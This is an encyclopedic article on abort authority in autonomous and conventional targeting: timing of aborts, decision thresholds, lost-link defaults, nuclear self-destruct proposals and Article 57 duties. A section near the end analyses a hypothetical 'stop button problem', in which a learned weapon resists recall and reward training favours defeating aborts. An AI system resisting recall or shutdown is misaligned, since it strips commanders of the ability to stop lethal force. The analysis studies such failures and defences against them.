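# Abort authority and late-arriving information in autonomous targeting

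## What it means to stop an attack that has begun

Abort authority in military targeting is the recognised power of a person or a system to stop an attack before it takes effect. It matters because circumstances can change while an attack is under way, or the information behind the decision to attack can turn out to have been wrong from the start. In an invented example, an aircraft fires a missile at a rocket launcher parked in a walled yard, 40 seconds' flight away. The crew looked over the yard before firing and saw nobody. Twenty-two seconds into the flight, a man wheels a bicycle through the gate. An analyst at a distant base sees him on live drone video, 18 seconds before the missile is due to hit.

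An analyst who sees the man may still be unable to stop the strike. The analyst may have no authority to call it off or no line to the crew, and the missile may be one that nobody can redirect after launch. The same difficulty arises when an air-defence battery fires at a radar track that proves to be a friendly aircraft. It also arises with a loitering munition, a weapon that circles an area while it or its operator looks for a target, if the facts change after it starts its dive.

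### Stages and windows

An attack has six stages. A sensor detects something, a person or a program identifies it, and someone decides to attack it. The weapon is then released, is guided to the target and hits it. The attack has begun once someone has made the decision. With a weapon that selects its own targets, the last human decision may be to switch it on, so detection and identification can come after the attack has begun.

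US forces divide the work differently. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's joint targeting manual, *JP 3-60* (2018), lists find, fix, track, target and engage as the steps for dealing with targets that emerge during operations. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) traces the wording to a 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force chief of staff; "engage" and "assess" were added later. In the U.S. Air Force's doctrine, *Targeting*, the target step covers legal restrictions, the estimate of collateral damage and the approval to attack. The engage step runs from the final confirmation that the target is hostile, through the order to the weapon's operator, to the action against the target. The engage step is too coarse for studying aborts because it includes release, flight and impact, and the means of stopping the attack change completely at release.

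Someone can still stop an attack before release, in flight or between successive shots. Before release, the crew can abort by not firing, whatever the weapon's design. In flight, somebody has to steer the weapon away, disarm it or destroy it, which is possible only if its design allows it. Steering a released weapon to a spot where it should harm no one is called "shift cold". Between successive shots, an abort cannot undo the first hit but can spare people from the next one. The time between shots may be very short, as when a crew releases two or more munitions in close succession, which US crews call RIPPLE.

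Radio procedure distinguishes between stopping an attack before and after weapons release. The Air Land Sea Space Application Center's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2025) lists the code words that the US armed services share. ABORT is an order to stop "prior to weapons release". CEASE FIRE forbids further firing but lets missiles in flight continue to intercept, as does CEASE ENGAGEMENT. HOLD FIRE is an emergency order to stop firing and destroy missiles in flight. A controller who calls CEASE FIRE on discovering that a track is friendly therefore prevents further shots but does not stop a missile already in flight.

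Aborting an attack, in the wider sense needed to cover all three windows, means stopping it before it takes effect, by withholding, diverting or disarming the weapon, or by destroying it in flight.

### Who may abort, and on what grounds

The authority to abort an attack need not belong to whoever ordered it. Under Air Force doctrine, the command post with the best information and direct communications to the weapon's operators holds the authority to engage, though for certain sensitive targets that authority may stay above the joint force commander. This rule covers starting attacks, but its reasoning applies at least as strongly to stopping them, since the person who first notices a change may be well below the person who approved the strike. Software can also hold abort authority, as when a missile's program breaks off the attack after its seeker loses the target.

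Abort criteria are conditions, set in advance, under which an attack must stop, such as a person on foot within 50 metres of the launcher or loss of the video picture during the final approach. Because part of the judgement has already been made, the analyst in the invented case only has to report a fact, and nobody has to weigh the man against the launcher in the seconds that remain. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) includes a broad criterion of this kind: a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area must terminate it or obtain further input from its operator.

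Strict criteria will sometimes stop an attack that was lawful and necessary. The Air Force tells commanders to balance the dangers of a hurried attack against harm to friendly forces and the loss of the target. In air defence the harm can be immediate, because a mistaken abort may let an incoming missile through.

### Late-arriving and stale information

Late-arriving information is information bearing on whether to attack that reaches the decision-maker or the weapon after the attack has begun. The fact itself can be new, as with the man with the bicycle, or old. A resident might have told a patrol an hour earlier that the building beside the yard was a clinic, and that message is also late if it reaches the crew after release.

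Target information is stale if it was once correct but has since become false and has not been updated. The crew's belief that the yard was empty became stale when the man came through the gate. If a friendly aircraft is mistaken for an enemy from the outset, the identification is not stale, because it was never correct, though the correction may still arrive late. A late warning must quickly reach somebody who can stop the attack. To catch stale information, somebody must look at the target again, because nobody sends a warning about a change that nobody has noticed.

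Late information can come from the weapon's own camera or seeker, which may get a better view as it closes on the target, with less time left to use it. Another aircraft may be sending video; in the US code list, ROVER marks a platform that can transmit its picture to a remote receiver. An analyst far from the fighting may see something in that video that the crew missed. People on the ground can count who is present. SLANT is the code word for such a count, so "slant 4/6/4" reports four men, six women and four children. Friendly forces may realize they are the target. A crew calls BUDDY SPIKE when its warning receiver shows that a friendly radar has locked on to its aircraft, and BITTERSWEET warns that an attack may hit friendly or neutral forces. VACANT means that equipment is no longer where the tasking placed it. The services evidently expect such messages, but the existence of these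 code words doesn't show that the messages arrive in time.

### What each class of weapon leaves a human able to stop

The usual classes of weapon come from the same US directive, which distinguishes them by who selects the target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches them to the popular shorthand of a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop.

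A *semi-autonomous weapon* (human in the loop), once activated, engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. The operator can always abort before release by holding fire, but the label does not guarantee that anyone can abort after release. The Department of Defense counts "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, provided that crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target is within the seeker's reach when the seeker switches on. Such a missile may have no communications link, in which case no one can call it back after launch. The department's directive does not cover munitions that an operator guides manually by laser or wire, even though an operator who steers a weapon all the way to its target can also steer it away.

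An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon* (human on the loop) selects and engages targets itself while an operator can intervene and halt it. The operator has a veto, so the attack goes ahead if she does nothing, whereas a semi-autonomous weapon does not attack unless its operator acts. The official definition requires that the operator be able to step in before "unacceptable levels of damage occur", which allows for some damage first. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, illustrate the difficulty with a thought experiment in which Weapon B chooses its own target and a human has very little time to override the choice. They answer that whether the human controls Weapon B depends on whether she is actually able to use her power. This is more than a technical question, because she also needs to know which legal, ethical and technical considerations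 should guide her. The problem is most acute in defence against sudden or massed attacks, a use for which US policy makes special provision.

An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. This class formally includes supervised weapons. Where nobody supervises (human out of the loop), a person's chance to stop the attack before release ends at activation. After that, an abort depends on the criteria in the software and what the sensors can detect. A program built to recognise rocket launchers may have no means of registering a man with a bicycle. The Congressional Research Service expects such weapons to be useful where communications are poor or absent, but those same conditions block late warnings from elsewhere.

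This bears on a dispute about what human control should mean. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) describes growing agreement that people may exercise their judgement before deployment, but holds that some minimum of human agency must remain. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) defines the rival idea of "meaningful human control" as direct oversight of a system's actions and intervention in them. When information arrives late, judgement exercised before deployment helps only if somebody foresaw the change and turned it into a criterion or a limit on the weapon's use. A supervisor who continues to oversee the system can in principle respond to unforeseen changes too, but only while they can see enough and act fast enough.

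The classes are also not entirely fixed. Some weapons can operate fully autonomously and are classed as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* pointed out in July 2026. A change of orders could therefore remove the operator's chance to hold fire without any change to the hardware. The definitions may change too. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS.

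### Why authority is not enough

Even if the analyst watching the yard has abort authority, the man is still in danger unless the analyst also has the information, a working channel to the weapon, and enough time left.

Even with a camera overhead, information can be missing or misread. A cloud may cover the yard, or the analyst may see the man and take him for one of the launcher's crew. Firlej and Taeihagh describe a further obstacle with supervised weapons, automation bias, which is people's tendency to accept a machine's decision even when it is wrong. A supervisor may have the evidence on the screen and still not treat it as a reason to intervene.

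The channel runs from drone to analyst to crew to missile, and a break at any point is enough to defeat the abort. US crews say HOLLOW when a video link is lost and have another call for predicting a loss, with the expected time in minutes. Even when the voice link works, a controller who hears ROGER in reply to an abort order does not yet know that the attack has stopped, because ALSSA defines the word as meaning that someone received the transmission, with no indication that they will comply. If contact with the weapon itself fails, the weapon continues, aborts or waits according to its lost-link default, which someone chose in advance without the late information.

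*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) grades this condition with a scale that was devised for cyber weapons but is easy to apply elsewhere. A system scores 0 for override if it has no abort path, 0.5 if the abort needs a channel that may be unavailable in operation, and 1 if a designated operator can abort at any moment. The time available to intervene is scored separately, which is sound because even a perfect link doesn't help an operator who has only half a second to act. The numbers deserve less trust because the weight given to each factor is a judgement, and the paper cites no published survey of experts to support it.

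Time is the hardest condition to work around. If noticing the man, reporting him, deciding, sending the order and turning the missile take 20 seconds in total, then 18 seconds are too few, however good the analyst and the link. The latest abort time, the last moment at which new information can appear and still prevent the impact, had already passed when the man reached the gate. Improving one condition can also worsen another. A second look at the video improves the information but uses up time, while a rule that lets the analyst order the abort directly saves time but gives up a second opinion. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of AI risk in general, gives nearly the same list (information, time and a workable means of stopping) and treats control as a property of the whole arrangement, so placing a human somewhere in it is not enough to establish control.

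### What different kinds of evidence can show

A calculation can show that an abort is impossible because its steps take longer than the weapon's flight, in which case no training will help. An abort that fits within the flight time may still fail, because the calculation assumes that somebody is watching and that the link holds.

Legal and policy texts establish who may stop an attack and who must, but they are weak evidence of what crews do. Firlej and Taeihagh, who studied the 2012 version of the US directive, found no specific guidance on how an operator should exercise the override. But they worked only from public documents, and rules of engagement, where such guidance might appear, are often secret. Similarly, weapon records such as manuals, budget papers and manufacturers' descriptions can establish that a missile has a data link or a self-destruct function, but not whether anyone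 has used it in time.

Experiments give more direct evidence of behaviour. Researchers can change the facts halfway through a simulated attack, vary one condition at a time, and measure who notices and how quickly. However, the participants know that nobody will die, and the experimenter has usually put the decisive information somewhere on the screen.

Investigators of real strikes can use recordings and logs to reconstruct who knew what at which second, and to show how a poor picture, a bad radio link and a short flight combined. But inquiries follow disasters, and successful aborts rarely lead to one, so a collection of investigations cannot be used to calculate how often aborts succeed.

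Tests can show that a particular weapon obeys an abort command under the conditions the testers chose. How well the result carries over to jamming, bad weather or an unfamiliar target depends on how demanding those conditions were. Results carry over even less well for software that learns from its own experience. Firlej and Taeihagh argue that no one can test such software exhaustively, and they cite a 2013 US planning document that found existing test ranges adequate for systems with "very limited autonomous capabilities".

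## How much time an abort needs and when to order one

An abort prevents the impact only if the last of its steps finishes before the weapon arrives, so the latest abort time follows by subtraction:

latest abort time = time of impact − (sensing + recognition + reporting + decision + transmission + diversion)

Suppose a missile flies for 30 seconds and the six steps take 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 6 seconds, or 15 seconds in total. These values are invented for illustration. The table shows the timeline for a change that appears 15 seconds after launch, the latest point that still leaves time to abort.

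| Step | Delay (seconds) | Clock when the step ends |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 1 | 16 |
| Recognition | 2 | 18 |
| Reporting | 3 | 21 |
| Decision | 2 | 23 |
| Transmission | 1 | 24 |
| Diversion | 6 | 30 |

Nobody can abort in time in response to a change that first appears in the second half of this flight. The order itself can come as late as second 23, because transmission and diversion together take seven seconds. If the change appears at second 10, the report reaches the decision-maker at second 16. She then has seven seconds to make a decision that takes two, so she can spend the other five reviewing the video again and still abort in time.

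Diversion takes the largest share of the time because a missile cannot change course instantly. If it can accelerate sideways at 20 metres per second squared, it moves ½ × 20 × 6², or 360 metres, off its original path in six seconds. In three seconds it moves only 90 metres, which may not be enough to clear a village.

On a longer flight, the period when news comes too late to act on is a smaller share of the total. If a cruise missile takes two hours to arrive, and news takes ten minutes to pass through the reporting chain and back to the missile, only changes in the last 8% of the flight come too late. But ten minutes is 40 times as long as the 15 seconds on the shorter flight, and people walk into a yard at the same rate whatever is flying towards it, so more of them are likely to enter when nobody can respond. The advantage of the long flight is that somebody can still respond to changes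 in the first 110 minutes.

Delays also vary from one attempt to the next. If the typical total is 15 seconds, about half of the aborts prompted by a change with 15 seconds left will fail. A commander who wants nine in ten to succeed has to plan for a longer total.

Some relevant times have been published for nuclear forces. An issue brief on presidential decision time by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) considers a hypothetical Russian missile launch. After US crews had identified and reported the attack and senior commanders had explained the options, the president would have "at most twelve minutes" to decide on a response. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) puts the flight time of a land-based US missile to Russia at about 30 minutes and that of a submarine-launched one at about half that. Radio could not reach the warhead for most of the last minute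 because hot ionised gas would surround it during re-entry. If a president took the full twelve minutes to decide whether to recall a missile, about 17 minutes would remain for detection, reporting and transmission with the land-based missile, and about two with the submarine-launched one. The twelve minutes is a limit on a decision to retaliate, and nobody measured it for an abort, but it suggests that a president's deliberation could take up most of a 15-minute flight.

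### The decision threshold

Having time to abort does not settle whether to do it. One way to compare the possible mistakes is to put numbers on them. Let p be the probability that the target is wrong, V the value of a correct strike and H the harm of a wrong one. Continuing gains V with probability 1 − p and costs H with probability p. Aborting, in this simplest version, gains and costs nothing. Aborting is therefore better when

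p × H > (1 − p) × V, which is the same as p > V/(V + H).

If a wrong strike does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good (H = 9V), the threshold is 1/10. A crew should then abort when there is a 10% chance that the target is wrong, even though it is probably right.

New information affects the abort decision by changing p, the probability that the target is wrong. Suppose that 2% of targets are wrong, and that an analyst warns the crew about 40% of the wrong targets and 5% of the right ones. In 1,000 attacks, she warns them about 8 of the 20 wrong targets and 49 of the 980 right ones. Because 8 of her 57 warnings are correct, a warning raises p from 2% to 14%, which is past the threshold.

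A crew that obeys every warning gives up 49 good strikes to prevent 8 bad ones. With H = 9V, obeying is still worthwhile, because it avoids harm worth 72V and forgoes strikes worth 49V. But the crew will discover afterwards that about six aborts in seven were unnecessary, so it may start to ignore the analyst. A second warning from an analyst whose errors were independent of the first's would raise p to 57%. If both analysts are watching the same blurred video, the second warning raises p much less.

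The threshold depends on the circumstances. If an abort leaves an even chance of striking the same target later, it gives up only half of V, and the threshold falls to about 5%. In air defence, the threshold can be much higher. If letting an incoming missile through would do ten times as much harm as shooting down a friendly aircraft, V is 10H and the threshold is 91%. The calculation is slightly different for a bystander, because the target is still a rocket launcher even if the man with the bicycle is standing next to it. The strike still has value V but would also harm him, so the crew should abort when the probability that he is there, multiplied by the harm to him, exceeds V.

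This model of the choice differs from the legal test. Lives and military advantage have no common unit, so somebody has to invent the ratio of H to V, and an officer who badly wants the target can invent a convenient one. In the air-defence case, a commander who followed the formula would fire at a track that was 90% likely to be an airliner. The law of war sets its own conditions for cancelling an attack, and a high V does not override them. The formula does show how much doubt a given ratio implies, which is useful to planners who write abort criteria in advance and have time to argue about the ratio.

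### The lost-link dilemma

An abort order achieves nothing if the link to the weapon has failed. The weapon then follows its lost-link default, and every default has a serious drawback. If the weapon aborts on losing contact, an enemy can defeat it with a jammer. If it continues, the person with abort authority cannot stop it wherever the enemy disrupts the link. A loitering munition can instead circle until contact returns or its fuel runs low, but a missile with 15 seconds left to fly cannot wait.

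Borja and Ramana, writing about US land-based nuclear missiles, quote the MIT software engineer Nancy Leveson's general point that "making the system safer may decrease reliability", and that making it more reliable may make it less safe. For an autonomous weapon, reliability here means hitting its target despite jamming, and safety means not hitting anything after its operator has lost the means to stop it.

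Some writers lean towards stopping. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagines a drone that normally checks a target with its own cameras, a human operator and outside intelligence. If the enemy cuts its communications, its cameras alone may not justify an attack, and it may have to withdraw. When a weapon cannot complete an engagement as intended, the US rule requires it to terminate the engagement or seek further input. This rule was already in the 2012 directive that Firlej and Taeihagh studied. A weapon with a dead link can only terminate. But a missile that loses its link on the way to a fixed target may still be able to complete the engagement as intended, so the rule need not stop it.

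The 10% threshold suggests a compromise for when the link is lost. The chance that the target is wrong, p, rises with the time since the operator last saw it, not with the loss of the link itself. Suppose p was 2% at the last confirmed look and rises by one percentage point a minute as people and vehicles move about. It reaches the threshold after eight minutes, so a designer could let the weapon continue if it will hit within eight minutes of that look, and make it abort otherwise. An enemy would have to jam this weapon for more than eight minutes to defeat it, while a few seconds would be enough against one that aborts as soon as it loses the link. The drawback is that nobody can save a person who walks in during those minutes, and a time limit that suits an empty desert would be far too long for a market.

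*Meaningful Human Command*, also by Devitt, proposes the "advance control directive", a formal instrument for choices that people must make in advance, such as this one. It is modelled on the document in which patients record what doctors should do once they can no longer decide for themselves. Commanders would work through fast engagements in slowed-down simulations and set the weapon's permitted actions while they had time to think. The directive would make it clear who was responsible for a default. However, the chapter also reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross demands timely human intervention and deactivation, and the directive would not meet that demand because nobody can intervene over a jammed link.

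### An enemy on the abort channel

Jamming can block a genuine abort order, but an enemy who could forge one might do far more damage. Fear of forged orders has kept abort functions off nuclear missiles. Allen and Levin write that recall was left out deliberately, out of concern that hostile radio signals could disable the weapons in flight. They draw on Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*, which quotes General Thomas Power, an early head of the US Strategic Air Command. Power objected that a recall or self-destruct mechanism would let agents with inside knowledge "dud" the weapon. His command put remotely triggered explosives on test missiles in case they flew off course, but refused to put them on operational missiles.

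Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, argued that engineers could meet the objection. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that a country responsible for an accidental or unauthorised launch would make every effort to destroy the weapon or render it harmless. Nearly two decades later, the United States had still deployed no system to do this. In Frankel's design, satellites and sensors near the silos would report every launch, and an official with launch authority would judge whether it was genuine. If it was not, a satellite would relay a coded self-destruct signal to the missile. The radio link would be easy to build because, by his calculation, a transmitter in geosynchronous orbit would need about 12 watts.

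The code would be a random string of 32 ones and zeros, which allows about four billion combinations. An enemy could broadcast them all in seconds, so the missile would accept only a few attempts. Even with 100 attempts the chance of guessing right is about one in 43 million. The operators would change the codes regularly and encrypt each new one with a random key that only the missile field and the control centre held. They could also store parts of a code in different places, so that a single spy could not steal all of it. (Splitting a code has a cost in time, since more than one centre has to respond before the signal can go out.)

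Spying was harder to rule out than guessing. McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, told Frankel, "The President would want to be told that there is no risk." Frankel answered with a second signal, the disable code, which the control centre would send after an irrevocable decision to attack. It would permanently switch off the destruct mechanism, making stolen codes worthless.

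This deals with Power's objection only for launches that nobody will want to take back. Frankel himself made an exception for a launch on warning, in which a president fires because sensors report an incoming attack. In that case the destruct mechanism has to stay on to give the president about 20 more minutes to find out whether the warning was false. While it stays on, a stolen code still works, so a president can't have both a guarantee against sabotage and the power to undo a mistaken order for the same missile at the same time.

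Frankel also considered the target country, which might retaliate unless it could see that the abort had worked. Disarming the warhead would be the cheapest method, but that country couldn't see it happen. A conventional explosion wouldn't be proof either, because an attacker could stage one that left the warhead intact. One of his suggestions was to detonate the warhead at very low yield high above the earth, where X-ray detectors could confirm its destruction.

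The official follow-up, a review of nuclear fail-safe measures that an advisory committee to the US defense secretary completed in 1992, is mostly unpublished. One of the committee's study groups dealt with remote destruction. According to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), the group weighed five options, labelled passive, active enable, active destruct, bi-national and open source. The committee's recommendations are not public. The review also covered coded locks that prevent a launch, which the navy had on its ballistic missile submarines by 1996 or 1997. Retired submarine commanders had told Frankel that they disliked both locks and destruct links, but if forced to choose they tended to prefer a destruct link, which leaves the captain free to fire.

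David Mosher and Lowell Schwartz of the research organisation RAND proposed the idea again in 2003, as one of ten measures against accidental nuclear war. At a seminar summarised in the Carnegie Endowment's *Beyond the Nuclear Shadow* (2003), Mosher singled out a different measure, sensors on missile silos, as particularly compelling. Mosher (2004), in *Choices For U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, scheduled a system to destroy missiles in mid-course for five to seven years later. Allen and Levin, a retired Marine general and a technology executive, made the case again in 2024, arguing that radio security is now far better. They proposed a one-way link with codes that operators would set just before launch. They are probably right about radio security, but Power worried about insiders, and they assume that nobody has tampered with the missile's electronics.

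Another way to reduce the need for aborts is to make mistaken launches rarer. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) urged the United States to take its land-based missiles off high alert and drop rapid-launch options from its plans. This would add time before launch, when a strike can be stopped without a radio link to the missile.

A forged abort that stops one loitering munition does less harm than the theft of nuclear codes, which could disarm a country. The harm would be closer in scale if a whole fleet of munitions shared a key or a software flaw. An enemy could also deceive the person using the abort channel instead of attacking the channel itself. Devitt describes a soldier in a tank who is aiming at a lawful target when the enemy takes over her data feed and falsely shows civilians in front of the building. She would hold fire without any fault in the abort channel.

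Such deception also endangers real civilians. In the example of the 1,000 attacks, suppose the enemy can produce a false warning for a fifth of the right targets. The crew then receives about 243 warnings, of which 8 are correct, and a warning raises p only to about 3%. A crew that knows this and follows the threshold will ignore every warning, including the 8 correct ones.

### Trusting a machine to stop but not to start

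Some of the difficulties above would ease if a person chose the target and the weapon could abort the attack, reversing the roles in an operator-supervised weapon. Devitt asks whether it would be moral for a projectile to abort by itself if a child walked into a building after launch, and answers that "preventing harms seems just".

The main argument for letting a machine veto attacks is that wrongly starting an attack causes H, while wrongly stopping one forfeits V. Where H is much larger than V, a mediocre machine may be good enough to stop attacks but nowhere near good enough to start them. A veto also leaves the decision to kill with the person who made it, and it saves time. In the 30-second flight, a missile that recognises the child itself doesn't have to wait for a report, a human decision and a transmission. If its own sensing and recognition take as long as the analyst's, the total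 delay falls from 15 seconds to 9, so the latest abort time moves from second 15 to second 21.

Devitt would let a drone act on probabilities alone when little is at stake, as in navigation, but would require knowledge and appropriate human input before it targets anyone. If holding fire counts as a low-risk action, a weapon could do it on weak evidence under her scheme, though she does not draw this conclusion herself.

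Holding fire can also be risky, however. A battery defending a ship against a missile may lose the ship if its software wrongly breaks off the engagement, and troops under fire may depend on a strike that a program set to abort readily cancels. In those cases V is large, and weighing the possible losses favors continuing the attack. A machine should therefore have a veto only over attacks where failure to strike is tolerable, and somebody has to judge that for each mission.

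Recognising a reason to stop can also be as hard as recognising a target. Colijn and Podar (2025) point out in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* that software trained in one environment loses accuracy as a war changes the surroundings, for instance when uniforms change. A veto trained to recognise civilians may likewise miss them if their appearance has changed since the training data was collected. Enemies can also learn what triggers the veto and surround their launchers with whatever the software classifies as a crowd.

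A veto may also make crews less careful about checking targets before they fire. Suppose the veto catches 80% of wrong targets, but crews come to rely on it and the share of wrong targets rises from 2% to 10%. Then 2% of attacks still hit the wrong target, the same as without the veto. Frankel considered a similar worry about nuclear missiles, that a president able to abort in flight might use launches to "play chicken", and thought it unrealistic given the record of the previous 40 years. But that record concerns presidents and nuclear war, and crews who fire often, at targets they will never see up close, have more opportunity to come to rely on the veto.

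Finally, a missile aborted in flight still has to come down somewhere. After discussing the projectile that aborts, Devitt considers one that calculates which corner of the building to hit, and asks whether it would still be under meaningful human control. A weapon that picks its own place to crash raises the same question, since people may be there too. The argument is safest when limited to software that withholds a weapon, disarms it, or steers it to a spot that a person chose before launch. Software that chooses the spot itself is selecting where to apply force, a decision that the argument was meant to leave to people.

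### Could a learning system resist recall?

Colijn and Podar also warn of a "stop button problem", in which a weapon with learned behaviour might receive an order to stop and not obey it. In their hypothetical scenario, commanders try to recall an autonomous unit after a situation calms down, but the unit treats the recall as contradicting its objective to "defend at all costs" and carries on. They support the claim with a single reference, a 2015 paper called *Corrigibility*, and report no case of a weapon behaving this way, either in use or in an experiment.

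Designers can train software by rewarding it for completed missions. An abort ends the mission without the reward, so if the software can affect whether an abort succeeds, training may favour behaviour that makes aborts fail. This can happen even if the software has no desires or fear of being switched off. Rewarding the software for obeying aborts can create the opposite problem. If an abort brings a larger reward than a completed mission, training may favour behaviour that provokes aborts.

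For the mechanism to operate, the learned software must handle the abort order itself or control something the order depends on, such as the radio or the weapon's position. Its training must also have rewarded results that an abort prevents. A drone whose software determines how to interpret messages from its commanders might meet the first condition, but a missile whose destruct circuit has its own receiver and power supply does not, regardless of how its guidance software learned to steer.

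Link failure and resistance to an abort order have different causes and remedies. When a link fails, the order never arrives or arrives garbled. These failures depend on distance, terrain, weather and jamming, and a better antenna or a second frequency helps. When a weapon resists, it receives and logs the order intact but continues anyway, more often when aborting would reduce its reward. A second frequency would not help in that case, but different training would, as would a separate circuit that disarms the warhead without passing through the learned software.

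Some refusals would look like resistance but have a more ordinary cause. A designer worried about forged aborts may program a weapon to reject any order that fails a security check, and a genuine order with an expired code will fail it. The weapon then receives the order and ignores it, as designed. Colijn and Podar's scenario can also be read this way, since a unit told to defend "at all costs" may simply be following a badly written instruction. Investigators who found that a weapon had ignored a recall would need to check the order's security code and the weapon's instructions before blaming what the weapon had learned.

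## What the law of war requires when the facts change

International law makes some aborts compulsory. The main rule is Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under this rule, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, as a hospital does. The same applies if it becomes apparent that the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

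The rule on excessive harm covers most cases in which civilians turn up late, but the presence of one civilian does not automatically make the harm excessive. If the launcher in the walled yard is about to fire on a town, a commander could reasonably judge that the advantage of destroying it outweighs the harm to the man with the bicycle. Article 57(2)(b) would then not oblige her to stop the missile.

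Another part of Article 57 might still oblige her, because it requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) set out its reading of these duties in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (ICRC, 2025), and reissued it in March 2026 with an executive summary and the same argument. A crew that has not yet fired, and can wait a minute for the man to leave, loses very little by suspending the attack. Once the missile is in flight, the crew can cancel the attack but not suspend it, so saving the man may mean giving up the whole strike.

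The treaty does not define how strong the evidence must be before a fact "becomes apparent". National military manuals do set standards for a related duty, verifying before an attack that the target is lawful. The international lawyer Aurel Sari compares these standards in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Norway allows an attack only if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while Britain gives a possible civilian the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is "substantial". An ICRC commentary on the Protocol calls for more information even if the doubt is slight.

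These standards lead to different results for the crew in the earlier example, where an analyst's warning raised the chance of a wrong target from 2% to 14%. Under the Norwegian test, the crew could continue, because the target would still be 86% likely to be lawful. A second, independent warning would cut that to 43%, and the crew would have to stop. Under the ICRC's commentary, the first warning alone would require them to find out more. The manuals adopted these standards for the decision to attack, so applying them to cancellation is an inference. But it would be odd if a doubt that forbids a crew to fire did not also require them to cancel the attack ten seconds after launch.

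Sari thinks the certainty required should depend on the military advantage and on the danger a misidentification would create, rather than on a fixed threshold. This is close to the reasoning behind the formula V/(V + H), but the legal standard is what a reasonable commander would do, with no number attached.

### Whose duty it is

The article does not specify who must cancel an attack. At the conference that drafted the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria held that the duties in Article 57(2) could realistically fall only on senior commanders. Switzerland entered a reservation to the article when it ratified in 1982 but withdrew it in 2005. Sari finds that most states now take a wider view. The British manual extends responsibility from commanders-in-chief down to individual soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. Responsibility depends on whether the person has any discretion over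 how the attack proceeds.

The drafting history supports this view. In 1973 the ICRC explained that its draft gave separate duties to the people who launch an attack because the planners' observations might have been partly mistaken, or circumstances might have changed profoundly since.

When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty to cancel extends only to those who have the authority and the practical possibility to do so. The US Department of Defense's law of war manual divides responsibility similarly, according to an analysis of shift cold in Just Security. Subordinates generally may not cancel an attack against specific orders merely because they disagree with the commander about proportionality. But if they learn something new about expected civilian casualties, they must report it promptly or, in appropriate circumstances, cancel or suspend the attack themselves.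 Under the manual, subordinates should generally have the authority to make such decisions, especially when the commander cannot keep track of the risk to civilians.

This leaves a gap when the analyst watching the yard has no authority over the strike and no way to contact the crew. The harm is apparent to her, but she cannot cancel the strike, and the crew, who could steer the missile away, have not seen the man. If a court looked at each person separately, it might find that nobody had broken Article 57(2)(b).

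A court could look instead at whoever set up the arrangement. Attackers must base their decisions on information from all sources reasonably available to them, and a headquarters that gives an analyst a video feed but no way to reach the crew has made her information unavailable by its own choice. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes prosecutor took a similar approach. Sari reports its conclusion that a commander must have a working system for collecting intelligence and order his forces to use whatever technical means they have to identify targets properly. A prosecutor would still have to show that a better arrangement was feasible, which may be difficult when a headquarters is short of radios, staff or time.

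### What "feasible" covers

Read literally, Article 57(2)(b) is absolute, because it does not contain the word "feasible". The customary rule, as the ICRC states it, requires each side to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend the attack. Feasible means practicable or practically possible given all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Once the latest abort time has passed, stopping the missile is no longer practicable, so the crew does not break the rule by failing to stop it.

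The wording does not end the duty when a weapon is released. The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence, and most of a missile's violence occurs at impact. Just Security reads the provision as designed for the people carrying out an attack, in the situation that leads crews to "shift cold", or steer a weapon in flight away from its target. The US manual gives the example of aircrews who "redirected a munition toward a different impact location" when they unexpectedly became concerned about civilians. The duty therefore applies before release, in flight and between successive shots. A crew that cannot stop its first missile can usually still withhold the second, so being unable to stop the first does not excuse firing again.

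The law is less clear on whether attackers must also keep watching. The words "becomes apparent" suggest a duty to react to information, not to search for it. On that reading, an attacker could avoid the duty to cancel by looking away after firing. The ICRC instead holds that attackers must keep collecting and analysing information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. It argues that earlier instructions are not enough by themselves because the duty to cancel continues after they are issued.

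A strict duty to watch every target would be hard to meet because no army has enough drones. The drafting conference also rejected a proposal that would have made attackers guarantee the identification of their targets. New Zealand's manual, which Sari cites on verification, tells commanders to consider the reconnaissance they have available and the risk to the people who would gather more information. The most defensible reading is that an attacker who already has a camera over the target must keep watching the feed, but does not have to divert a drone from troops under fire to get that view.

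An obligation to keep an abort link is even harder to find in existing law. An artillery shell has no such link, and that alone does not make firing one unlawful. States have also written explicit rules of this kind when they wanted them, but Article 57 contains nothing comparable. A 1907 Hague convention required certain naval contact mines to become harmless once the user lost control of them, an early form of lost-link default. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts some weapons from its ban only if their submunitions have electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation features, among other conditions.

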